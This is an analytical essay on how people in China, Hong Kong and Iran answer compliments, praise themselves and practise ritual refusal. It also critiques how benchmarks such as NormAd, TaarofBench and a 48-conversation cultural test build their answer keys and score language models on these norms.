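The interviews also showed that the wording of a reply can fail to reveal whether the speaker accepts the praise. A young man praised the figure of a friend's mother, and the friend answered "you're joking". Earlier researchers had classed this phrase as rejection, but she told Yun He that she had meant "of course", and the young man had understood her that way. In another conversation, a student explained a point about the physics of light, and a friend called him "superb". He replied that he had learned it in senior high school. This could look like a neutral explanation, but he said afterwards that he had meant to reject the praise.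 A model judge (a language model that scores another model's replies) has only the words to go on and could misclassify both replies.

How people answer a compliment can depend as much on who is listening as on who is speaking. Jia reports a 2021 study by Xia and colleagues of natural conversations in Beijing. When only two people were present, the recipient accepted 44% of compliments and rejected 20%. With a third person present, acceptance fell to 18% and rejection rose to 28%. This drop in acceptance is larger than the difference between the generations Yun He compared. The occasion may matter too. In a study of Chinese New Year celebrations in Singapore that Jia also summarizes, people rejected 53% of compliments.

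### How Chinese students judge the replies

Spencer-Oatey and Ng asked 168 students in Mainland China and 158 in Hong Kong to rate replies to praise. In each of their five scenes a young man has clearly done well, for example by coming top in an examination or scoring the winning goal in a football match. The average ratings for appropriateness, where 5 is the best, were:

| Type of reply | Mainland China | Hong Kong |
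|---|---|---|
| Thanks ("Thank you") | 4.15 | 4.05 |
| Agreement ("Yes, I'm really pleased with the mark") | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| Set phrase ("No, you're flattering me!") | 3.09 | 3.98 |
| Denial ("No, no, I did badly") | 2.17 | 2.97 |

The two groups gave almost the same ratings to thanks and agreement, but the mainland students rated both forms of rejection much lower. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Hong Kong was a British colony until 1997, so if Western influence makes people dislike rejection, the Hong Kong students should have disliked it more. The results within the mainland fit the theory no better. Students in Guilin, a smaller inland city, rated rejection lower than students in Shanghai did, although most of the Guilin group were studying Chinese and many in Shanghai were studying international business.

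Spencer-Oatey and Ng report a suggestion from Yueguo Gu, the linguist who described self-denigration in Chinese. Gu thought Hong Kong's colonial past might lead people there to hold on to traditional manners to protect a Chinese identity, while people on the mainland felt no such need. Spencer-Oatey and Ng found this intuitively convincing but did not test it.

In their comments, mainland students often called denial insincere, and one wrote that "excessive modesty equals conceit". Another pointed out that a footballer who says he played badly implies that the person praising him is a poor judge of football. Some thought that rejecting a close friend's praise sounded cold. These objections are stronger in the five scenes, because a student who has just come top in an exam is plainly not telling the truth when he says he did badly. The students might have been less critical of someone who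 denied that her dress was pretty.

### Accepting without agreeing

Culpeper and Pat (2021), in *Compliment responses in Hong Kong*, studied how students answer praise on WhatsApp. In 2017 they asked business undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong to imagine that their project group had complimented them on their slides. The students wrote 364 replies. Most replies combined several strategies, such as thanking the group and laughing, so the researchers counted 811 strategies in total. Of these, 64% accepted the compliment, 27% deflected it and 8% rejected it.

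Students wrote 80 of the messages with a researcher present and the rest in classrooms, so none came from a real group chat. Student chats of this kind also tend to be in English, so the results may show how young people in Hong Kong answer praise in English more than how they answer it in Cantonese.

The students expressed gratitude 319 times but explicitly agreed with the compliment only seven times. When the researchers asked some of them to comment on their own messages, several described expressions of thanks or pleasure as humble. Thanking therefore avoids the problem that Pomerantz described, because the recipient acknowledges the compliment without agreeing with it. Counting every acceptance as immodest would misinterpret most of these messages.

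The researchers also asked for a more polite and a less polite version of the reply. Acceptance made up about 65% of the strategies in both, but the more polite replies used an average of 2.6 strategies per message, compared with 1.7 in the less polite ones. A test that only checks whether a model accepts or rejects praise would miss this difference.

### Disagreement within one group

Jia studied how far people with similar backgrounds agree about replies to compliments. In April 2019, 512 students of English at Chinese universities each read one short scene in which a character named Xiaohong is complimented on her speech, her new dress or her English. Jia randomly assigned each student a version in which Xiaohong accepts, deflects or rejects the compliment. The students wrote down why they thought she had answered that way and then rated her reply.

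On a five-point scale of appropriateness, acceptance averaged 3.43, deflection 2.92 and rejection 2.81. Students found acceptance a little more conceited than rejection, but it left them with a better impression of Xiaohong.

Individual ratings varied widely around these averages. The type of reply explained only about 8% of the variation in the ratings for appropriateness. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a student who read an acceptance would have given a higher score than a student who read a rejection only about two times in three. One student gave an acceptance full marks for appropriateness because it suited "the American mentality". Another gave an acceptance a 2 and described Xiaohong as confident but not modest. Each student saw only one reply, so we can't know from this experiment how many would have preferred a rejection if they had seen all three.

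The preference for acceptance disappeared when the compliment was about Xiaohong's English. Jia suggests that the students may have been weighing two sets of norms, since the person praising Xiaohong in that scene was an American. A simpler explanation is the wording of Xiaohong's replies. She accepts the compliment on her dress by saying that it is her favourite, but accepts the one on her English by saying that she got full marks in her spoken English class, which many people would find boastful anywhere. Jia acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the wording.

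According to Jia, the reasons that students attributed to Xiaohong explain their ratings better than their age or gender does. Those who thought she was deflecting out of modesty rated the reply 3.04 for appropriateness, and the others rated it 2.75. But all of the students were between 18 and 29, so the study could show little about the effect of age. The ratings may also have influenced the interpretations, since someone who likes a reply may look for a flattering reason for it. Students who interpreted a reply the same way still disagreed about how appropriate it was. Of the 187 students who read a rejection, 173 thought that Xiaohong was being modest, but the ratings for rejection varied as much as those for acceptance.

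Chen has criticised this kind of research for producing little more than a list of facts that everyone expected. Linguists may be right to want more from it, but anyone writing an answer key needs to know how much people disagree, and a list of facts about that is useful.

### Praising oneself

People risk sounding like braggarts when they mention their own success, because they have to raise the subject themselves instead of responding to someone else's compliment.

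Wu (2011), in *A conversation analysis of self-praising in everyday Mandarin interaction*, examined how speakers praise themselves in about 35 hours of face-to-face conversation recorded in Beijing and Hebei between 2001 and 2010. Wu describes three techniques, illustrated here with invented examples. Speakers can qualify the praise, as in "I cook quite well, but only simple dishes". They can disclaim an extreme version of it, as in "I'm not saying I'm the best in the office, but people do bring me their problems". Or they can present the success as a complaint, as in "It's exhausting, the boss gives me all the important clients".

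Wu (2012) adds two techniques that people use when they recount an event. They repeat what somebody else said ("the teacher told us mine was the only one without a mistake"), or they report "just the facts" ("I finished at nine, and they were there until midnight"). In both cases, the speaker gives the evidence and lets the listener draw the flattering conclusion.

A ritual refusal of praise works because both people recognise it as a ritual, whereas a boast phrased as a complaint works best if the listener believes the complaint is at least partly sincere. When such a boast fails, English speakers disparagingly call it a "humblebrag".

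Speakers in other cultures use these techniques too. *The Interactional Organization of Self-praise* (Speer, 2012) also analyses how speakers praise themselves by reporting other people's compliments. *'I'm rich, you know?'*, a study of Japanese conversation, lists similar devices from earlier research, including disclaimers, complaints, presenting an achievement as news and praising a whole group the speaker belongs to. It also treats self-praise as a kind of performance, to which the speaker's choice of a word for "I" contributes. In recorded telephone calls between Korean parents, speakers often praise their own children, but the parent on the other end of the call often brings up the child's success, which lets the speaker agree with praise instead of starting it.

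Self-praise can also be quite open. Ren and Guo (2020), in *Self-praise on Chinese social networking sites*, studied 300 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Explicit praise without softening was the most common type, followed by softened praise and then hints. The method may have affected this ranking, because open boasts are easier to find than hidden ones. Other users don't always approve. *Responses to self-praise on Chinese social media* examines 569 replies to 75 such posts. The replies included compliments and congratulations, but also evasions and challenges.

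Wu's recordings and the Weibo posts show that a rule such as "Chinese speakers don't praise themselves" would be wrong. The same person might boast openly on Weibo but indirectly over dinner, for example by complaining about having too many important clients. Neither source shows how often Chinese speakers praise themselves compared with other people.

### Writing an answer key for praise

An answer key based on Chen's 1993 figures would mark "thank you" as the wrong reply to a compliment in Xi'an, but by 2008 most students there wrote replies that accepted the compliment. The older claim still circulates, partly through books such as the one by Gao and Ting-Toomey that Spencer-Oatey and Ng set out to check. A language model's training data probably includes many versions of it. If a test's correct answers come from the same books, a model can score well by repeating an outdated description.

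If a test replaced the old answer with "Chinese speakers accept compliments", it would wrongly fail a model for turning down praise in the role of a 60-year-old at dinner with friends, although Yun He's older speakers did so 42% of the time. Besides saying that the speaker is Chinese, a scene should at least specify the speaker's age, the place, the relationship and whether anyone else is listening, since each of these may change the answer.

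Even a detailed scene will often have several acceptable replies. One solution is to have a panel of local judges rate each reply and to mark a model down only for replies that most of them dislike. "No, no, I did badly" from a student who has come top would probably be marked down on the mainland, where its average rating was 2.17, but probably not in Hong Kong, where the average was close to the middle of the scale. Another solution is to run the same scene many times and compare the mix of the model's replies with the mix that people give. This would catch a model that always says "thank you", but it requires good figures on what people say, and nobody has collected them for most situations.

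Both methods also need recent data, but research takes a long time to publish. Jia's 2026 paper uses ratings that students gave in April 2019.

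## Tests in which the model picks an answer

Selection tests are simple to score, because a program only has to compare the model's choice with the answer key. Writing the key is harder, since people from the same country often disagree about the best reply, and their preferences can change within a generation.

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) uses 48 short conversations and deals with disagreement by accepting a range of replies instead of a single correct one. In NormAd, an older and much larger test, the model judges whether somebody in each story behaved acceptably. Both groups of researchers concluded that models do best on the norms of Western or English-speaking countries. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, mainly because of how the answer keys work.

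### Six situations and eight relationships

Havaldar and colleagues consulted four professors who study culture in psychology, behavioural science and communication. Together they chose six common situations in which the ideal reply would differ between cultures, and matched each with a scale of style. Three of the situations are offering and accepting food, talking about personal accomplishments and failures, and giving critical feedback. In the published examples for the other three scales, somebody asks for a favour, reports damage or talks about a worry.

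| Scale | Example scene | Near one end | Near the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insistence to yielding | A grandparent offers a child some apple pie | "You must take a slice of it right now!" | "You may have a slice if you'd like." |
| Pride to shame | A parent tells a child about a career setback | The parent "conquered" it | The parent "suffered" it and learned a "hard lesson" |
| Politeness to rudeness | A boss comments on an employee's slides | The slides "might benefit" from less text | The slides are "horribly text-cluttered" |
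| Gratitude to expectation | Someone asks a friend to buy groceries | "I would really appreciate it" | "You need to pick up some groceries" |
| Directness to indirectness | A neighbour reports storm damage to a shared roof | The storm damaged the roof | "I've heard our roof might be affected" |
| Self-disclosure to secrecy | A husband tells his wife about stress at work | He is "really scared about our future" | "There's nothing serious going on" |

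The researchers combined each situation with eight relationships, which gave 48 conversations. The relationships come from family (husband and wife, parent and child, grandparent and grandchild), the workplace (boss and employee, two coworkers) and daily life (friends, neighbours, strangers). For each combination, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a scene, an opening line and five graded replies. The researchers checked all 240 replies and edited about 30 to make them sound natural.

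The five replies are meant to convey the same message in different styles. This works well for the groceries, but less well for the roof. A neighbour who saw the damage and says "I'm not certain" claims to know less than he does, which changes the content as well as the style. Likewise, the husband who says nothing serious is going on tells his wife something different from the one who is scared.

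The food example also doesn't test the difficult part of food offers, which is judging when to stop refusing. Havaldar and colleagues chose this situation partly because some cultures expect a guest to refuse first and accept later. In the apple pie scene, however, the model chooses the grandparent's words, and only one turn counts, so the scene can test only how hard a grandparent should press.

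### Three raters for each country

To find out which replies suit which culture, the researchers recruited 24 people, three each from the United States, India, China, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria. Eight of them, including all three Americans, were volunteers at the researchers' own University of Pennsylvania. The other 16 came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone read the conversations in English and picked the reply that best fitted the culture they grew up in.

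Some of the raters' choices depended on the relationship as well as the country. The Indian raters expected more gratitude at work than at home, where family members could take help for granted. Havaldar and colleagues connect this with a strong sense of duty in Indian families. The American raters preferred more self-disclosure than any other group did, especially at work and in daily life. The Nigerian raters favoured insistence about food and gifts in every kind of relationship. These patterns are plausible, but three people are too few to establish any of them.

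### What counts as a correct reply

The replies to each conversation have numbers from 1 to 5 along the scale. For each country, the researchers calculate the mean of the three raters' choices, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the choices spread. The acceptable range is then

μ ± 0.674σ

In a normal distribution, or bell curve, half of all values lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the mean, so the range is meant to cover the middle half of opinion in the country. The researchers then round both ends to whole numbers. In their example, a range from 1.25 to 2.67 makes replies 1, 2 and 3 correct.

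Havaldar and colleagues don't report how often a blind guess would succeed. The calculations below are not theirs, but they follow from the published rule. Suppose that the three raters choose replies 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the range runs from 1.33 to 2.67 and rounds to 1 and 3. Three of the five replies are correct, and a guess succeeds 60% of the time. If all three raters choose reply 2, the standard deviation is zero, only reply 2 is correct, and a guess succeeds 20% of the time. Other combinations give other results:

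| Raters' choices | Range before rounding | Correct replies | Success of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 to 2.00 | 2 | 20% |
| 2, 2, 3 | 1.94 to 2.72 | 2 and 3 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 to 2.67 | 1, 2 and 3 | 60% |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.89 to 2.44 | 1 and 2 | 40% |
| 1, 1, 5 | 0.78 to 3.89 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 80% |

The more the raters disagree, the easier it usually is for a model that knows nothing about the country to pick an accepted reply. The last two rows show another oddity. When the raters choose 1, 1 and 3, the key accepts reply 2, which nobody chose, and marks reply 3 as wrong, although a local rater preferred it. The rule would make more sense with several dozen raters whose opinions clustered around one point on the scale.

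The rule also makes it hard to say what a good score would be. Suppose that half the people in a country would choose reply 2, a quarter would choose reply 1 and a quarter reply 3. Averaged over every possible set of three raters, a blind guess would succeed 41% of the time, another person from the same country 75% of the time, and a model that always chose the most popular reply 97% of the time. A model could score well below 100% and still answer as well as a typical local. Havaldar and colleagues did not test any additional people against the key, so nobody knows how well locals would score.

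### The scores by country

Each model saw the country, the scene, the two characters, the opening line and the five replies. The prompt told it that it was an expert in intercultural communication and asked only for a number. Havaldar and colleagues presented the results at a workshop in November 2025, so all five models are older than the leading ones of December 2026. The scores are percentages of the 48 conversations:

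| Country | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 | 71 | 63 | 60 | 71 | 64 |
| Netherlands | 65 | 56 | 73 | 56 | 69 | 64 |
| Nigeria | 58 | 60 | 54 | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| China | 56 | 54 | 56 | 48 | 65 | 56 |
| Mexico | 52 | 58 | 67 | 46 | 56 | 56 |
| Japan | 50 | 60 | 58 | 46 | 46 | 52 |
| Korea | 52 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 56 | 52 |
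| India | 48 | 54 | 44 | 54 | 46 | 49 |

The averages for China and Korea are recalculated from the five models' scores and differ from the paper's by less than a point. Averaged over all eight countries, the models' scores range from 53% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 59% for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An OpenAI model wrote the conversations, but this doesn't seem to have given the two OpenAI models much of an advantage.

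Havaldar and colleagues conclude that the models perform best in Western cultures. The United States and the Netherlands have the highest scores, but the differences are uncertain because each score is based on only 48 conversations. The standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/48), is about 7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points in each direction.

The average over five models is less precise than an average of five independent scores would be, because all five models answered the same conversations and were scored against the same key. If they mostly made mistakes on the same conversations, the average is hardly more precise than a single model's score. Depending on how much their mistakes overlapped, the 15-point gap between the United States and India is roughly 1.5 to 3.3 times its standard error. Some gap would also appear by chance alone, because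 these two countries have the highest and lowest of eight averages. The five countries from Nigeria to Korea in the table span only seven points, too little to rank them.

These calculations leave out the larger problem that the success rate for guessing can differ by country. If the American raters disagreed more than the Indian raters, more replies would count as correct on the American key, and a model could score higher on it without knowing more about Americans. If the American raters agreed more, the models' real advantage on American norms would be larger than 15 points. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could calculate the success rate for guessing in each country and compare it with the models' scores.

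Country averages of 49% to 64% therefore show that the models often chose replies outside the accepted range. The averages are compatible with an advantage for Western countries but don't establish one, and they can't show how far the models fall short of local people. In the example with a guessing rate of 41% and a local score of 75%, most of the averages would be roughly midway between those two figures.

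The paper gives only total scores. Scores by situation would be useful, since a model might handle compliments well and offers badly, but they would be imprecise. Each situation has only eight conversations, so a single model's score for one situation in one country would have a standard error of about 18 points.

### Stories to judge

In an example from *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), Michael eagerly empties his plate at a dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. Many hosts would be pleased, but according to the paper this is a mistake in Egypt, where guests should leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation.

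NormAd contains 2,633 stories about social behaviour in 75 countries. The model has to classify the behaviour in each story as acceptable, unacceptable or neither, and it gets each story with three levels of help. For a story about a meal in Egypt, the hardest version gives only the country, so the model has to supply the fact that Egyptians leave some food. An easier version adds a general value, in this case respect for the host's effort in preparing the meal. The easiest version gives the rule itself, that it is correct to leave a small amount on the plate, which makes the task mostly reading comprehension.

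Rao and colleagues took the norms from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website. For each topic and country, they had GPT-4 Turbo write nine stories that named no place, three for each possible answer (acceptable, unacceptable or neutral). For the neutral stories, they used a norm from a part of the world with a different culture, so that the rule would not apply to what happened. They then used GPT-4 to remove stories that didn't fit their rule. The final set has 943 acceptable, 875 unacceptable and 815 neutral stories.

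Among the models of 2024, GPT-4 applied an explicit rule best, answering 87.6% correctly. Mistral 7B Instruct, a much smaller model, scored 81.8%, and Llama 2 70B scored 71.3%. The best models scored only 59% to 63% when given the country and a value, and 51% to 56% when given the country alone.

People did better, but the comparison is limited. Two Indian graduate students judged 480 stories with the rule in front of them, and their combined answers were 95.6% correct. For the version with a country and a value, three students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories from their own country. Their reported accuracy was 91.6%, based on only 36 stories. The South Korean students agreed with the answer key on just 60% of the few stories labeled unacceptable.

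Nobody measured how well people do when given only the country. Rao and colleagues point out that most people don't know the customs of all 75 countries, and that even local people may not know all of their own country's norms. A model that scores 56% in this version may do worse than a well-informed local, but it could well do better than a typical person asked about the whole set.

### Gifts are harder than meals

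NormAd sorts its stories into eating, visiting, gifts and basic etiquette. The models of 2024 did best on eating and worst on gifts, even when the prompt included the rule. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the detail in many gift norms, which may specify a number, a colour or a way of presenting the gift. In one story, the rule is to give an odd number of flowers but never 13. Anna brings 11 roses, which follows the rule, but GPT-3.5 Turbo judged her behaviour unacceptable.

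GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on an example closer to ritual refusal. Emily's host offers her a wrapped gift. Emily says she can't accept it, the host insists, and Emily then takes it with both hands and thanks her. The model labelled this unacceptable, even when the prompt included the rule that one should politely decline a gift before accepting. It may have treated the rule as an instruction to refuse, or treated Emily's acceptance as contradicting her refusal.

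Such cases are a small part of NormAd, and its four categories don't closely match the kinds of exchange linguists study. For example, NormAd counts the Cultural Atlas's topic on taarof as basic etiquette. A model may score low on gifts because it handles ritual refusals badly, or because it doesn't know how many roses to give.

### What newer models score

In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) reran NormAd in November 2026 with seven models, six of them newer than those in the original study. They used a corrected version with 2,615 stories, so the results are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Five were small models that anyone can download. The other two, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were much stronger, though not the leading models of December 2026.

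| | Explicit rule | Country and value | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2024 | 87.6% | 59–63% | 51–56% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |
| People | 95.6% | 91.6% | Not measured |

Singh and colleagues show that the neutral stories largely explain why two years of progress seemed to make little difference to results on the version with only a country. In one story, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The matching rule is about wearing neat clothes, which has nothing to do with Maria's behaviour, so the correct answer is "neither". In the version with only a country, however, the model is given the story and the word "Peru" but not the rule. "Acceptable" is then a sensible answer, but the answer key marks it as wrong.

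Neutral stories, for which the expected answer is "neither", make up 30.5% of the test. When given only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna gave that answer for 1% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash for none. A model that never answers "neither" can score at most 69.5%, so Gemini's 65.3% is close to that maximum. Singh and colleagues' scores for each type of story imply that, given only the country, Gemini judged about 94% of the acceptable and unacceptable stories correctly and GPT-5.6 Luna about 80%, both well above their overall scores.

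The two models also make different kinds of mistakes. Singh and colleagues removed the neutral stories and asked for a yes or no answer. When told only the country, both models rejected very few acceptable stories, but GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 40% of the unacceptable ones, compared with 8% for Gemini. Of 22 stories in which somebody breaks a Latin American norm about gifts, GPT-5.6 Luna approved of 19 and Gemini approved of one. Rao and colleagues found in 2024 that models lean towards approval, and at least one fairly recent model still does.

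The difference could come from reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash always reasons in hidden text before it answers, while the researchers switched this off for GPT-5.6 Luna. Asking GPT-5.6 Luna to write a short explanation first hardly changed its accuracy when given only the country. This makes reasoning a less likely cause, but a short explanation may not be an adequate substitute for hidden reasoning.

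Gifts were still the hardest category. When given only the country, the seven models averaged 47% on gifts and about 54% on each of the other three categories, weighting the three types of answer equally. Eating no longer stood out as easier than visiting or basic etiquette. Five of the seven models are small, so these averages are a poor guide to how the best current models handle gifts.

### Several tests based on one atlas

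The Cultural Atlas, which aims to teach the Australian public about other cultures, is more careful than many etiquette guides. Its profiles draw on interviews with members of each community, and academics, religious leaders and community experts review the profiles. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it describes only the dominant culture of each country and leaves out much of the variation between regions and social classes.

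Many other results also draw on the Atlas, most of them through NormAd. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) gives models background information from a search before they judge NormAd's stories. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reuses the stories and the prompt to study whether debate between models helps. *Whose Norms?* (2026) turns some of the stories into conflicts between a cultural norm and the preferences of the people involved. That paper's other source, CultureAtlas, is separate from the Atlas and derived from Wikipedia.

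For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to turn the Atlas's own profiles of 75 countries into 9,261 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The correct answer is for the host to put it aside and open it later because, according to the Atlas, people there don't open gifts immediately.

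These tests are useful for comparing models or methods, but they can't confirm each other's answer keys because they all draw on the Atlas. If the Atlas is wrong or out of date about gifts in Indonesia, a test based on it will probably reward the wrong answer, and a second test will repeat the error. A model trained on the Atlas would do well on all of them. Models have quite likely been trained on it, since its profiles are freely available online.

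The same problem affects the finding that models do better on Western norms. Rao and colleagues found that the strongest models of 2024 did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic ones. *Cultural Compass* (2026) extended this result to newer models and a different task by applying NormAd's norms to answers that Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote freely. All three violated the norms less often for countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden than for China or South Korea. But if the Atlas describes Sweden more accurately than South Korea, both studies would find a Western advantage even in a model that was equally accurate about both countries.

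The quality checks don't rule this out, because most of them compare the tests with the Atlas and not with life in the countries themselves. Rao and colleagues asked workers in the United States, Mexico and India to check 300 stories, and the workers confirmed 87% of the answers. The workers had the Atlas's text and the rule to go by, so they didn't need to know anything about the country. Arif and colleagues had three people rate how well the scenarios reflected the documented norms, and the average rating was 4.79 out of 5. Both checks show that the language models copied the Atlas fairly faithfully. The 36 stories that Indian, Chinese and South Korean students judged are a better test of whether the Atlas is right, but there are very few of them.

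The purpose of the Atlas may also affect which norms end up in the tests. Writers preparing Australians for other cultures have good reason to emphasise customs that would surprise an Australian, and less reason to mention the many occasions when a plain "thank you" works everywhere. A test built from such a guide will probably make countries look more different than they are.

Havaldar and colleagues took their answer key from the 24 raters and did not use the Atlas. Despite the small numbers, their results therefore provide somewhat more independent support for a Western advantage than another Atlas-based test would. The two tests still share some weaknesses, as both are entirely in English and use situations written by an OpenAI model.

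### When a country stands for a culture

All of these keys treat a country as if it were a culture. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that they use nationality and language as proxies for culture, and that neither matches it perfectly. With three raters, the key for India may depend mostly on which three Indians took part. If 60% of a country's people prefer one of two replies and the rest prefer the other, the majority of a random group of three will prefer the less popular reply about 35% of the time. Raters who volunteer at an American university or do paid studies in English are also not a random sample of their country.

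The Atlas draws on many more people but condenses what they say into one description per country. Arif and colleagues describe its norms as preferences rather than universal truths, because people within a country differ, but each of their scenarios has only one correct answer. An Indonesian host who opens presents from her sister straight away would therefore get the question about gifts wrong if she answered from her own habit.

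A test can also name a country without requiring much knowledge of it. Arif and colleagues ran their scenarios on three small and medium-sized models, with and without naming the country. Without any cultural information, the models chose the correct action 70% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the country raised the scores to between 76% and 87%. GPT-4's accuracy on NormAd, averaged over the three types of answer, was 44% with no context and 49% with the country. Much of a model's score therefore comes from knowledge of good manners in general, or from picking the answer that sounds more considerate. The gain from adding the country measures cultural knowledge better than the score itself, but Havaldar and colleagues don't report this gain for their conversations.

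Naming the country also spares the model from working out which culture applies. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, divide the task into three abilities: noticing that a question depends on culture, then working out which culture is relevant, and finally giving a suitable answer. They include NormAd among the tests that often "reduce culture to isolated data points". Their own list of cultural topics also started mainly from geographic cultures, though they think it could be adapted to groups defined by religion or language.

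When Havaldar and colleagues tell a model that a conversation takes place in Japan, they test only the last of these abilities. But a user who asks how to reply to a neighbour's offer of food may not mention a country. Dev and colleagues think that a model without enough clues should acknowledge the ambiguity instead of assuming a Western setting. Neither Havaldar and colleagues' test nor NormAd gives credit for this. In the first, all five replies to each conversation are things that a character could say, and in NormAd, "neither" means that the rule doesn't apply, so the model can't answer by asking which culture is involved.

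## Role-play tests of Persian ritual politeness

In a free-writing test, the model writes its own reply, as it does when it talks to a user. The scene with the Iranian boss who offers coffee comes from TaarofBench, a free-writing test that Gohari Sadr and colleagues presented in November 2025. They also had people write replies to some of the scenes, so we can compare the models with Iranians and with people who don't know the custom.

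### How a scene works

Each scene has six parts. In this one, the model plays a neighbour who needs eggs:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | An apartment in Iran |
| User's role | A woman |
| Model's role | Her neighbour |
| Context | The neighbour has run out of eggs and has come to borrow some |
| User's words | "Come in, don't just stand at the door." |
| Expected reply | The neighbour should turn down the invitation at first |

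The model receives everything except the expected reply, with an instruction to write only the next turn in the conversation. The prompt doesn't mention taarof, so the model has to infer that the situation calls for it.

The researchers wrote 150 scenes and had GPT-4 produce two variations on each, with different people, places and wording but the same expected behaviour, for a total of 450. (One passage in the paper gives 100 original scenes, but only 150 fits that total.) Five native Persian speakers reviewed the resulting scenes, which cover 12 topics, including gifts, invitations, compliments, requests and paying the bill.

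Persian norms call for taarof in 70% of the scenes, and in the other 30% it would be out of place. In one of that 30%, a cooking teacher who is unsure about a new cake asks a student to taste it, and a student who politely declined would seem unwilling to help.

The cues can be subtle. According to the answer key, a chief executive should accept an employee's traditional tea in one scene, but in another should refuse a glass of water that a board member offers during a break. The difference is presumably that the employee is sharing something personal. Some Iranians might well disagree with one answer or the other.

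GPT-4 also acts as the judge. It reads the scene, the reply and the expected behaviour, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply shows that behaviour. To check these verdicts, the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 47 of them (94%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 84% to 98%. Even at 84%, the judge's mistakes could not account for a 40-point gap between models and native speakers.

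The judge's task is fairly easy because it has the answer key and doesn't need to know anything about Iran. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) gave newer models a harder judging task, without a key. They asked people in 12 countries whether an AI system in a short text was showing a problem such as stereotyping or political bias, then asked the models the same questions. Gemini 3 Flash, which they chose as their judge, matched the majority view in each country only 68% of the time. The subject was different and there were three possible answers instead of two, but the result suggests that GPT-4's 94% depends heavily on the key. However, a judge with a key may reject a good reply that the key's writers didn't think of.

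### What the scores show

The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 and Dorna. The table compares them with three groups of 11 people, who each answered 30 of the scenes. The heritage speakers have a family connection to Persian.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
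| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Llama 3 did best where taarof was expected, but the ranking of the models is unreliable. A score on about 315 scenes has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and the uncertainty is larger still because the scenes come in groups of three that share an expected reply. When the researchers later trained Llama 3 on some of the scenes, they reported starting scores of 39% on those scenes and 37% on the rest. These can't average to the 42% in their main results, so a model's score probably varies by a few points between runs. The gap between the models and the native speakers is far larger than these uncertainties.

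The overall score is a poor guide to whether a model understands taarof. A model that never used taarof would fail almost every scene that calls for it and pass almost all the others, scoring about 30% overall. A model that always used it would score about 70%, even though it would also be ignoring the situation. The paper gives the five models overall scores of only 52% to 56%. The 56%, for DeepSeek V3, looks too high. The model scored 36.6% where taarof was expected, so it would have needed to get practically all the other scenes right, and no model got more than 93% of those.

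A more useful measure is how much more often someone uses taarof when the scene calls for it than when it doesn't. If we treat every failure in the right-hand column as a misplaced use of taarof, native speakers used it in 82% of the scenes that called for it and 9% of the others, a difference of 73 points. The difference was 24 points for non-Iranians and must have been between 10 and 35 points for each model. The models did distinguish between the two kinds of scene, but only about as well as people who had not learned the custom.

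The pattern fits the bias towards Western-style directness that Gohari Sadr and colleagues proposed, because most of the published failures involve accepting an offer or saying plainly what one wants. The high scores where taarof is out of place are then weak evidence that the models can judge when to use it, since a direct speaker would accept the cake anyway. But the non-Iranians' scores have the same pattern, so it isn't peculiar to language models. Both groups seem to have responded as they usually do.

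The clearest evidence for this comes from an experiment that removed the words "in Iran" from the scenes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 scored about the same without them. When these models refused politely in English, they were probably replying as they would have to a scene set in any country. Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5, so the country cue made some difference to the two small models.

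### Gifts were easiest, requests and compliments hardest

All five models did best on gifts, which were the hardest category in NormAd. In TaarofBench, a model mostly has to say something like "you shouldn't have" before accepting a gift, as English speakers also do. It doesn't need to know facts such as how many flowers to bring. Models may therefore have scored low on gifts in NormAd more because they lacked such facts than because they struggled with ritual refusals.

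Requests were among the hardest scenes for the models. In one, the model plays a man in a grocery store who can't reach the top shelf, and a woman remarks that they always keep the good stuff high up. Llama 3 cheerfully agreed and asked her to get down a jar of saffron. A Persian speaker should hesitate before asking for help so directly. This may be difficult for a model because it has to play someone who wants the saffron but doesn't ask for it, while its training has mostly rewarded it for completing tasks.

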